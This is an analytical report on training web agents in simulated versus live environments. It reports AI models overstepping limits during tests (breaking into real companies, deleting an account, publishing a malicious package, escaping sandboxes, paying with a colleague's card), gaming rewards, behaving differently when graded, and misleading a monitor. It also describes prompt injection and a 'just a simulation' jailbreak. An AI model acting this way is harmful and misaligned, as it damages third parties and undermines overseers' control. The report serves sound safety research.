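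They also estimated how much generated environments are worth compared with the ones researchers already use. In an equal mixture, an environment that AWM wrote in code was worth 0.71 of an existing one, and a DreamGym environment, which a model simulates, was worth 0.59. The second figure also reflects DreamGym's generated attempts, so the two are only roughly comparable. The existing environments ran on the researchers' own machines, so neither figure measures how generated environments compare with live systems.

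On these estimates, new worlds are the best use of money as long as each costs less than about $40. VeriEnv's replicas cost $3.60 each. WebHarbor's probably cost more than $40, because reviewers spend two to six hours on each, although the estimate doesn't account for differences in quality.

Bai and colleagues and Chae and colleagues also got better results with more variety, and Kar and colleagues mostly got better results from invented websites than from exact recordings. The exception is CUA-Gym, where Wang and colleagues gained more from extra attempts than from extra environments.

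Skills learned on generated websites can even carry over to other kinds of software. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), RL on generated websites raised an agent's score from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.5% to 31.4% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on the phone tasks of MobileWorld.

Accuracy still matters. Fara-1.5's results showed that a copy of a website is useful when the developer knows the agent will use that site. Invented websites also have to work, because defects such as missing buttons weaken the training. The evidence favours many working environments over a few that look exactly right, but none of these experiments gave both approaches the same budget and then compared the agents on the live web.

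### Redesigned websites

An agent can also overfit to one website design. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different periods of the web. The tasks and data are the same in every design, but the layout, code and some of the steps needed to complete the tasks differ. For example, the search box might be at the bottom of the page in an early design and hidden behind an icon in a modern one.

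They trained small models to imitate a stronger agent's successful attempts. These are the success rates of a model with 4 billion parameters, which read the pages as structured text:

| Designs used in training | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (mostly minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
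| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design alone halved the model's success on the modern one, compared with no training. Training on five designs raised its success on the sixth, which was not used in training, from 23.0% to 29.7%.

Variety may not account for all of that improvement. Each design came with its own recorded attempts, so the model trained on five designs had about five times as much data as a model trained on one. Ishmam and Marino found that more data of this kind helps on its own. But a shortage of data doesn't explain why training on one design made the model worse on others. The agents also learned only by imitation, and RL might have produced less rigid behavior.

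Redesigns probably affect agents that work from screenshots more than those that work from structured text. Across the six designs, one untrained vision model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% with marked-up screenshots, but only from 19.4% to 27.5% with structured text.

### Transfer between different kinds of environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a larger jump in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used RL to train each model in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop; ALFWorld; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using search results; TextCraft, a game about crafting items; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The table shows the changes in score for a 7-billion-parameter model.

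| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Transfer was usually positive but small, averaging 3.4 points. It was strongest between environments that needed similar skills. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box.

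Practice on BabyAI, however, lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI's interface lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list and could no longer choose valid actions without it. But the same training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't always have this effect.

A follow-up experiment tested the explanation by training one 3-billion-parameter model with the list and another with only a few fixed examples of valid actions. Their success rates on BabyAI rose by 4.8 and 5.0 percentage points. When tested without the list, they scored 27.3% and 28.1%, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model, so the agent trained with the list had not become dependent on it. Neither agent improved on ALFWorld, where both stayed at 1.3%.

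This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. The follow-up didn't include WebShop or the larger model, where the sharp fall occurred. The 1.3% success rate on ALFWorld was one success in 80 games, which left almost no room for a decline. The gains on BabyAI were also far smaller than the 24.7 points Xi's team reported for a model of the same size, so the agents may not have trained enough to develop bad habits.

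A grid world also differs from a shop far more than a replica of a shop does, so these results are weak evidence of how well a good replica works. But they show that RL in one environment doesn't automatically produce a generally capable agent. Training in all five environments, together or one after another, produced agents that did well in each.

### What substitutes usually leave out

Even a varied collection of substitutes tends to omit the same parts of the live web. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these omissions much better than others:

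- **Bot checks.** These clearly stop trained agents, as the live tests in OpenWebRL and *WebHarbor* showed, but those tests didn't measure whether practising with bot checks helps.
- **Advertisements.** Ishmam and Marino give an example of pop-up advertisements disrupting an agent in their modern shop. They didn't test the same design without the advertisements, so their effect on the success rate is unknown.
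- **Delays and outages.** Liu and colleagues name timeouts and incomplete replies as likely causes of failure but don't measure them. Sakib trained agents with unreliable tools, but compared two ways of assigning the faults, not training with and without them.
- **Hostile content.** None of the experiments above compares agents that did and didn't practise on pages designed to mislead them. The tests with conflicting search results are the nearest substitute.
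- **Other users.** *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that simulation is least faithful when a language model plays the person whom the agent is helping, because such models make agents look more capable than they are. That is different from strangers changing the environment, such as by buying the last kettle while the agent compares prices, and none of the experiments above isolates this effect.

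A developer could add several of these to a replica with little effort, using software that delays pages, drops requests, shows pop-ups or marks items as sold out at random moments. This would extend domain randomisation from how a website looks to how it behaves. Bot checks are harder to imitate because, like hostile pages, they change in response to what agents do.

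## What simulation prevents, and how it has failed

Substitute environments usually leave out hostile pages, which is one reason to use them. Live access carries two other risks, and substitutes protect against some of the three better than others.

### Three risks of live access

The most obvious risk of training an agent on live websites is that it harms other people through ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product a thousand times. Training on a replica removes this risk, while developers using live websites can only reduce it, for example by blocking payments.

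Hostile content can also reach the agent. Google describes indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to agents that browse. Someone hides instructions in a web page or product review, and an agent that reads them may make a payment or send out private data without its user's approval. A substitute stops attackers from writing new pages for the agent, but it can still contain text they wrote earlier, such as a malicious review on a shop page that the developer recorded. Every replay of that page will include the review, though it can do little damage because the agent has no real account to misuse.

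Finally, a capable agent can act outside its task, for example by searching for passwords or probing the network for an easier way to earn its reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its ROME model, describes how the agent used the network during RL training in ways that nobody had requested or authorised and that went beyond the intended sandbox.

A substitute alone does not remove this last risk, because the replica determines only what the agent sees when it visits the shop. The network settings determine what else the agent can reach, so it can practise in an invented shop on a machine connected to the real internet.

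| Risk | Live websites | Substitute with an open connection | Sealed substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that harm others | Present | Absent while the agent stays inside the substitute | Absent |
| Hostile content | Present | Present in copied pages and anything the agent reaches outside | Only what the developer copied or planted |
| Acting outside the task | Present | Present | Contained only if the seal holds |

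### Google's sealed copy of the web

In November 2026, Google's Chrome security team described a sealed environment called Mirror Dimension. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), it contains thousands of generated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. Google uses it for the agents behind Chrome's auto browse feature, which visits websites and fills in forms for the user. Engineers Aaron Selya and Charles Qian argue that training and evaluating these agents on the real internet would be irresponsible, and also ineffective because the web keeps changing.

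In Mirror Dimension, the agent uses real web addresses, but its requests don't reach the real sites. When it opens www.youtube.com, for example, the sandbox intercepts the connection and passes it to a local proxy server, which returns a generated website. Chrome would normally detect the interception and block the page, because it checks each website's certificate, a digital proof of identity. The proxy therefore creates a certificate for every request and signs it with a Google authority that the sandboxed copy of Chrome already trusts.

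A person chooses which scenarios to cover, and AI agents build the websites. A research agent writes the specification, which for a shop might include product filters, promotional codes and a cart that keeps its contents. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then check for errors, such as forms that accept invalid input or pages that display badly on small screens.

Google's engineers can also plant hostile instructions in a page's text, images or accessibility labels at any step of a task. An engineer working by hand can write and test a few dozen attacks a day, while the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants per engineer.

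Google wanted the websites to be realistic because models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Hosting all the websites at one obvious test address would have been such a sign, as would static or half-finished pages. The engineers originally selected each attack with a parameter in the page's address, but models often recognised the test from it. The engineers now put that information in a request header, so the address looks normal.

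This matters because a model that ignores hidden instructions only when it recognises a test will seem safer than it is. Training has a similar problem, because if every training page looks artificial, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to ignore hidden instructions everywhere or only on pages that look artificial.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that its actions can't hurt anyone. Mediasat reports that a hacking group called Aur0ra exploited this by repeatedly telling Cursor's coding agent that the malicious operations were only a simulation.

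### Tests with an open connection

Several models made a similar mistake in 2026, though no attacker encouraged them. In September, Claude's developer, Anthropic, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases of its models breaking into real systems. All four happened during tests, not training.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

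| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
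| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then took administrator access to an unrelated system | It used up its token budget |

The version of Opus 4.6 first tried to give up, but the command for ending the test didn't work. The model tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic later reran part of the research model's test with a working way to stop, and the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An environment with no working way to stop can therefore lead an agent to take actions it would otherwise avoid.

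Anthropic's first account of these incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of them and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were simulated. By September, after further investigation, Anthropic had concluded that its models were also at fault because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued with their tasks.

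The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. When automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

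The researchers also edited the record of the incident and had the model continue from there. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of continuations in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of cases.

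The research model investigated much more carefully but still reached the wrong conclusion. It found the genuine security certificates of real companies and decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. The idea has some basis, because Mirror Dimension also uses real addresses and certificates that the browser accepts. Anthropic does not say that its models had trained in an environment like that, but it does say that many of its training environments are simulations and that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in one when unsure.

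Realism makes tests more informative, but an agent that often practises on convincing copies has less reason to trust signs that a website is real. An agent would be safer if it kept to the systems named in its task, whether or not they seemed real.

Recognising that a system is real isn't enough to stop a model from attacking it. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real had little effect. In Anthropic's reruns, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A banner prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, mostly limited to reading data, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

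These findings come from four incidents, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It was also assessing its own products, although it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including some from RL training, and found no other case of similar severity. The incidents are therefore evidence of what can happen when a simulation leaks, but not of how often training runs leak.

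### When the seal itself breaks

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's systems.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents working on a cybersecurity task in separate sandboxes could all reach the same internal package registry. They used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents later took part in the intrusion. A local package mirror can therefore connect sandboxes that were meant to be separate.

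Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Isolating the environment could not have prevented this, because the test required an open connection.

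Developers can also monitor what an agent does. Anthropic now halts training and testing runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. However, a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also mislead a monitor. One monitor that reviewed transcripts after the incident flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic hid that reasoning.

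### Does harmless practice teach recklessness?

These incidents raise a concern about simulation itself. An agent that practises where nothing matters might learn to act as if nothing ever matters.

Suppose an agent has to buy a kettle in a simulated shop. It has no card of its own but can see a colleague's card details, and its reward depends only on whether the order is completed. In four of eight attempts, the agent uses the colleague's card without permission, and three of these succeed. In the other four, it looks for an approved way to pay, and only one succeeds. Half the attempts succeed, so under GRPO each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The attempts with the colleague's card average +0.5 and the others −0.5, so training makes unauthorised use of the card more likely.

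The unauthorised payment became more common because it tended to accompany success, though it was not itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that links the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In RL, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a small simulation using GRPO, a trait that did not affect reward became more common when it was correlated with the rewarded quality and less common when the correlation was negative, but it could not spread if it never appeared in any attempt.

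*Alignment by Socialization* shows how such training could undo earlier good behaviour. In its model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. It counts how often each choice has been rewarded and divides its future choices in the same proportions. If it has seen 80 rewards for following the rule and 20 for completing the task, it breaks the rule 20% of the time. After 30 rounds in a sandbox that rewards only the task, the counts are 80 and 50, so it breaks the rule 38% of the time. After 60, it breaks the rule half the time.

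An agent with ten times as much earlier experience would take ten times as long to change this much. Brennan and colleagues conclude that deeper training in good conduct is harder to reverse, although violations can appear well before the agent's main tendency changes. They illustrated their results with small neural networks and do not claim that language models learn the same way.

Both arguments depend on what the reward check counts. If the kettle task moved to a real shop, the colleague would lose real money, but the agent would still receive its reward unless the check detected the misuse. An agent learns from the harm it does to other people only if the developer lowers its reward for that harm, and developers can omit this penalty as easily on live websites as in simulation.

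Simulation may also create a danger by giving the agent an excuse for bad behavior. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL training attempts, the model behaved recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. The model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, guessed passwords and reset other people's accounts. These attempts were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had a defect that made the intended solution impossible.

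The model was right that these websites were fake. During training, the share of attempts in which it used this as an excuse fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% in the affected groups of tasks. If the environments had consistently rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common. However, the figures include only cases where the model wrote the excuse down, and a habit can become rarer in training tasks but still appear in unfamiliar situations.

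The evidence against badly designed rewards is stronger. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on environments that encouraged cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. Anthropic suspects that learning to cheat in flawed environments is also the main reason some models try to escape their sandboxes.

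The effect of learning to cheat may still be limited to certain situations. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post about the Anthropic experiment on cheating by Qi and colleagues (2026), reports that the model trained to cheat behaved no worse than the ordinary one on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. For instance, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would misbehave on such tasks if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. This suggests it had learned how to behave when someone was scoring it, which would make such training especially dangerous if the model mistook a real job for a test.

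### Penalising forbidden actions

The main reply to the concern about recklessness is that simulation is the only safe place to penalise forbidden actions, because RL can only discourage what the agent tries. If an agent took a forbidden action in 1% of OpenWebRL's 54,000 attempts, training it on live websites to stop would involve about 540 real incidents.

Penalising use of the colleague's card can reverse what the agent learns from the kettle task. If the reward check counts any purchase with that card as a failure, only one of the eight attempts succeeds. It gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. The four attempts that used the card now average −0.38 and the four that didn't average +0.38, so training favours the approved way to pay.

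This works only if the agent sometimes succeeds honestly. If there is no approved way to pay, every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing, so the developer has to reward it for stopping. Anthropic builds environments like this by changing existing tasks so that a legitimate obstacle makes them impossible. The agent earns a reward only if it accepts that it can't finish and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

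To test the effect of a wider range of such environments on Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the final model with a version that started from the same point midway through RL but trained in more of them. A language model scored how badly each model twisted its reasoning to justify continuing, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score was about 5.2 at the shared starting point, 4.1 for the final model and 2.8 for the version with the extra environments.

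The result is also relevant to the incidents because Anthropic had left an early set of these environments out of training for the released Mythos 5. Weak evidence had suggested that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake and says it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. But the released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the environments were not the only difference.

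Newer models trained with more of these environments do better, though not perfectly. These are the results of two simulated tests:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a cybersecurity test | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic had also repaired or removed flawed environments, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding restraint. In the cybersecurity test, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

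According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's usual RL and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human wellbeing. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating. Later harmful training also eroded these traits less easily, which fits Brennan and colleagues' prediction that well-established conduct is harder to reverse. But the training used conversations, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that can spend money or run code.

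The evidence supports the reply more than the original concern. Simulations can encourage recklessness if they don't account for harm or can't be completed honestly, but rewarding restraint in them seems to reduce it. Nobody has shown that an agent trained this way behaves equally well in a real environment, whether it knows the environment is real or wrongly doubts it.

### Varied practice and reward-seeking

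Training in many different environments improves transfer, but it might also encourage reward-seeking, in which an agent tries to work out what its grader will reward and does that even when its user wants something else. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent might order a kettle that passes the grader's check, whether or not it suits the customer.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why particular traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

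Suppose a developer can run 64,000 attempts. With eight practice shops, the agent gets 8,000 attempts in each, enough to learn habits suited to that shop. With 800 shops, it gets only 80 attempts in each. All 64,000 attempts still give it practice at strategies that help in every shop, so those strategies gain an advantage over habits suited to one shop.

*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it the dominant strategy by the end of training. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

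The same reasoning applies to useful general strategies, such as checking a product's details before buying it, and should apply to restraint if every environment penalises harm. Variety reinforces whatever behaviour is consistently rewarded, so it makes errors in the reward check more serious when many environments share them. If the checks in 800 simulated shops all ignore unauthorised payments, the agent can learn in every shop that such payments carry no penalty.

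So far, experiments disagree about whether RL turns real language models into reward-seekers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run. Each version was taught that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the models were trained differently. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because neither varied the number of environments.

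## Whether a developer that trained only in simulation could keep up

Keeping RL off live systems would prevent many accidents, but few developers will do it if rivals that train on the live web build better agents. Under this policy, a developer's agent might be worse at real tasks, substitutes for live systems might cost more than live access, and building them might delay a release. How large these disadvantages are depends on how much live access the developer gives up.

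### Three policies

Under the strictest policy, the agent has no access to live systems and does all its RL in sealed substitutes. For example, it practises buying kettles on replica shopping sites and looks up reviews in a stored collection of pages.

A second policy also lets the agent read the live web, but not write to it. The agent can search and open public pages, for example to compare today's kettle prices in real shops. It can log in, place orders and send messages only in replicas.

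Under the third policy, the agent learns most of its skills in substitute environments and then makes a limited number of supervised attempts on live systems. For example, it might buy a few real kettles with a test card while a person approves each order.

A developer that let its agents read live sites but not act on them would miss little of the live training that researchers have published. OpenWebRL's tasks mostly involved looking things up, and Microsoft's Fara-1.5 team stopped its agent before logins and payments. A less cautious rival could let its agents practise real purchases, but shops would probably block the agents.

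Read-only web access is hard to enforce. Blocking every POST request would stop the agent from submitting most forms, but it would also break websites that use POST for searches. Allowing every GET request would let the agent follow some links that change things, such as one that cancels a subscription, and the agent could leak private data by including it in a web address. A safer design gives the agent a search tool and a page-reading tool that have no accounts, cookies or saved passwords. The agent can still load hostile pages, and its requests still use other people's servers.

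Supervision is practical only if the live stage is small. After starting in a simulator, DreamGym's agents did well with one sixteenth of the usual practice in the original environment. If the same fraction were enough for OpenWebRL, its 54,000 live attempts would fall to about 3,400. A person could watch those in about 280 hours at five minutes per attempt, compared with 4,500 hours for the full run. But DreamGym's original environments were research test beds, so the right fraction for live websites is unknown.

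All three policies restrict only training, so the developer could still test its agents on live websites. It would need to, because scores on replicas are too high. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points higher on *WebHarbor*'s copies of the WebVoyager websites than on the live ones. The agents ranked in the same order on both, so replicas may be good enough for choosing between versions of an agent.

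### The market for practice websites

Leading developers already train agents in simulation, partly because live websites often block bots. Div Garg, whose company AGI copies websites for AI developers, told The New York Times that a real website would block the thousands of agents that training runs at once. The article, which The Star republished as *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), adds that Amazon and Airbnb often bar bots, especially those that repeat the same task. AGI sells imitations called Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail.

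*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 companies that sell training environments. It reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 copies would cost about $6 million, and the buyer can reuse them to train later models.

More complex products cost more to copy. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. One interviewee mentioned prices of around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. Several agreed that a single task, including its reward check, typically costs $200 to $2,000. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

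Total spending is less certain. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, written by an investor in this market, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. It forecast that leading developers' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave Anthropic well short of $1 billion.

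Sales have grown quickly. The Information reports that one seller, Fleet, went from $1 million in annualized revenue in late 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026, and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. The revenue figure is one quarter's sales multiplied by four, so sales may not continue at that rate.

Even $1 billion would be small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain compare it with OpenAI's projected spending of $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two figures are for different companies, but the comparison suggests that a leading developer could afford to replace live practice with simulation if simulation taught the same skills.

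A developer can also learn from live systems without letting agents practise on them. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between AI developers and product companies, such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, and think the product companies probably help to create environments or tasks. Google owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets and can see how people use them. OpenAI says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. A developer could learn from such records that, for example, its replicas lack a new checkout page. A small company with few customers and no partners would find it harder to keep its simulations up to date.

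### What the leading developers disclose

The market shows that leading developers value simulation, but it doesn't show how much they also train on live systems. They disclose little about this in their public documents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that part of the models' RL involves using graphical interfaces in "complex and realistic containers". In that training, the models don't work directly on a developer's ordinary computer, but the containers could be either sealed or connected to the internet. Anthropic has separately said that many of its training environments are simulations, without giving a proportion.

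OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, doesn't mention RL environments or live access during training, and the standard form has no field for either. The nearest category is "other sources of data", where OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks. That data could include copied websites, but a reader can't tell.

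OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the crawlers they use to collect text from the web. OpenAI says its crawler respects websites' instructions to bots and is not designed to get around CAPTCHAs or open password-protected pages. Anthropic describes similar limits. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether an agent that visits a website during RL would follow the same rules.

Google built Mirror Dimension to keep Chrome's browsing agents off the real internet, but that doesn't show how it trains its other models.

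Researchers who publish smaller agents often disclose much more than the companies that build the strongest models. The Fara-1.5 team, for instance, gave the exact shares of live and replica data in its training mixture. For the strongest models, nobody outside those companies can currently calculate how much live practice a simulation-only developer would give up.

### A cost comparison

The costs of building replicas are easier to estimate. Taking the middle of the ranges for WebHarbor's human review, 2.5 rounds of 1.5 hours for each of 153 websites, gives

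153 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 574 hours

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the review would cost $28,700. VeriEnv's coding agents built simpler replicas for $3.60 each, so $36 each seems a reasonable allowance for WebHarbor's larger ones. That adds $5,500, for a total of $34,200, or about $220 per website.

This total is probably too low because it leaves out the time contributors spent planning the websites and guiding the coding agents. Another 20 hours per website would raise the cost to about $1,200. That is still far below the market price of $20,000, though that price also has to cover the seller's other costs and profit.

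Live websites are free to visit, but practising on them has recurring costs. A developer may have to pay for searches or for a browser service that gets past blocks. If a share b of attempts is blocked, the developer has to make 1 / (1 − b) attempts for each useful one. With F as the cost of building the replicas and d as the extra cost of each live attempt, replicas become cheaper after about

F × (1 − b) / d

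useful attempts. This leaves out the costs that both kinds of training share, such as computing and judging, and assumes that an attempt on a replica teaches as much as one on a live website.

The table uses the 38% blocking rate that WebHarbor measured on Online-Mind2Web. The extra costs of 10 cents and $1 are assumptions. For scale, 10 cents would pay for about 11 of the Google searches in the ZeroSearch experiments, and renting cloud phones for GUI-GENESIS would have cost about $2.33 per live attempt.

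| Source of the 153 websites | Cost | Break-even if a live attempt costs 10 cents more | Break-even if it costs $1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents at VeriEnv's price, without review | $550 | 3,400 attempts | 340 attempts |
| Coding agents, with human review | $34,200 | 212,000 attempts | 21,200 attempts |
| Bought at $20,000 each | $3.06 million | 19 million attempts | 1.9 million attempts |

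At 10 cents, reviewed replicas would pay for themselves after about four runs the size of OpenWebRL's, and at $1, before the end of the first run. A better-filtered pool of live websites would favour live training somewhat. If only 10% of attempts were blocked, the 212,000 would rise to about 308,000.

Live training can therefore cost less for a small team that plans one run of simple web searches. A large developer that trains many agents would quickly recover the cost of reviewed replicas, but might never recover the cost of bought replicas through savings on live access alone. It buys replicas mainly so that its agents can practise tasks that live websites don't allow.

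More expensive websites can be better value. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL. At that rate, training on WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks would cost $8.4 million, far more than building the websites. Saving $200 on a replica makes little sense if a broken button then wastes the computing for its tasks. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many companies use coding agents to make copies that are buggy and useless for training.

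Building replicas also takes time. WebHarbor took about five months, but its contributors were volunteers. Ten paid reviewers working 40 hours a week could do 574 hours of checking in about a week and a half, and coding agents can build many websites in parallel. For a developer with enough staff, the delay is more likely to be weeks than months.

Anthropic has already accepted a delay of that length for safety reasons. In 2026, it paused its higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks while it built a monitoring system. It kept releasing competitive models that year, but other training could continue during the pause, and the pause's effect on the models' capabilities is unknown.

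### Why a simulation-only developer might fall behind

The published comparisons used small models. WebHarbor trained a single model with 4 billion parameters, and the local search engine that came within 1.88 points of live search was used to train a model with 7 billion. A small model still has basic skills to learn, such as using filters and recovering from wrong clicks, and it can learn them in a replica. The strongest models have mostly learned these skills. Their remaining errors may depend more on the unusual pages and failures that replicas leave out. If so, avoiding live websites would limit performance more as models improve.

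Frontier models can also quickly solve all the tasks in a set of replicas. GPT-6 Astra nearly did so with WebHarbor's test tasks, scoring 95% with the judging agent and 87% with the database checks. WebHarbor reports that the model passed more than 95% on both measures, but its own results don't support that figure for the database checks.

Tasks with high success rates provide little training signal for RL. If every task had a 95% success rate, all eight attempts would succeed in 66% of groups, and those groups would provide no signal for GRPO. At an 87% success rate, this would happen in 33% of groups. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

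The suite went from difficult to nearly solved within months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, passed only 27% of the tasks through the same interface, according to the database checks. It passed 80% in a different agent program, so part of the later improvement may have come from better use of the interface. Either way, GPT-6 Astra was passing most of the tasks by the time WebHarbor was released.

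A developer that has exhausted its tasks can still write harder ones for the same replica websites or combine several replicas. Kourabi and Patel describe joining a copy of Slack to a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can change the request halfway through the work. At $200 to $2,000 each, 1,000 new tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million, which a leading developer can afford. Maintaining quality across so many tasks is harder than paying for them. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is.

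Current and rare content is harder to reproduce in simulation. A developer can copy the most popular shopping websites, but not every local council's planning website or the news that breaks during training. Letting the agent read live websites but not change them would solve most of this problem. Under the strictest policy, which rules out even live reading, the developer would have to keep adding new pages to its collection, and its agent would still get less practice with obscure websites.

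A developer that relies entirely on simulation also depends on its environments being well made. Some of the environments used to train Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen but gave the model no password, and RL rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123". When Anthropic tested its released models on similar login screens not used in training, all of them tried to guess the password in every attempt.

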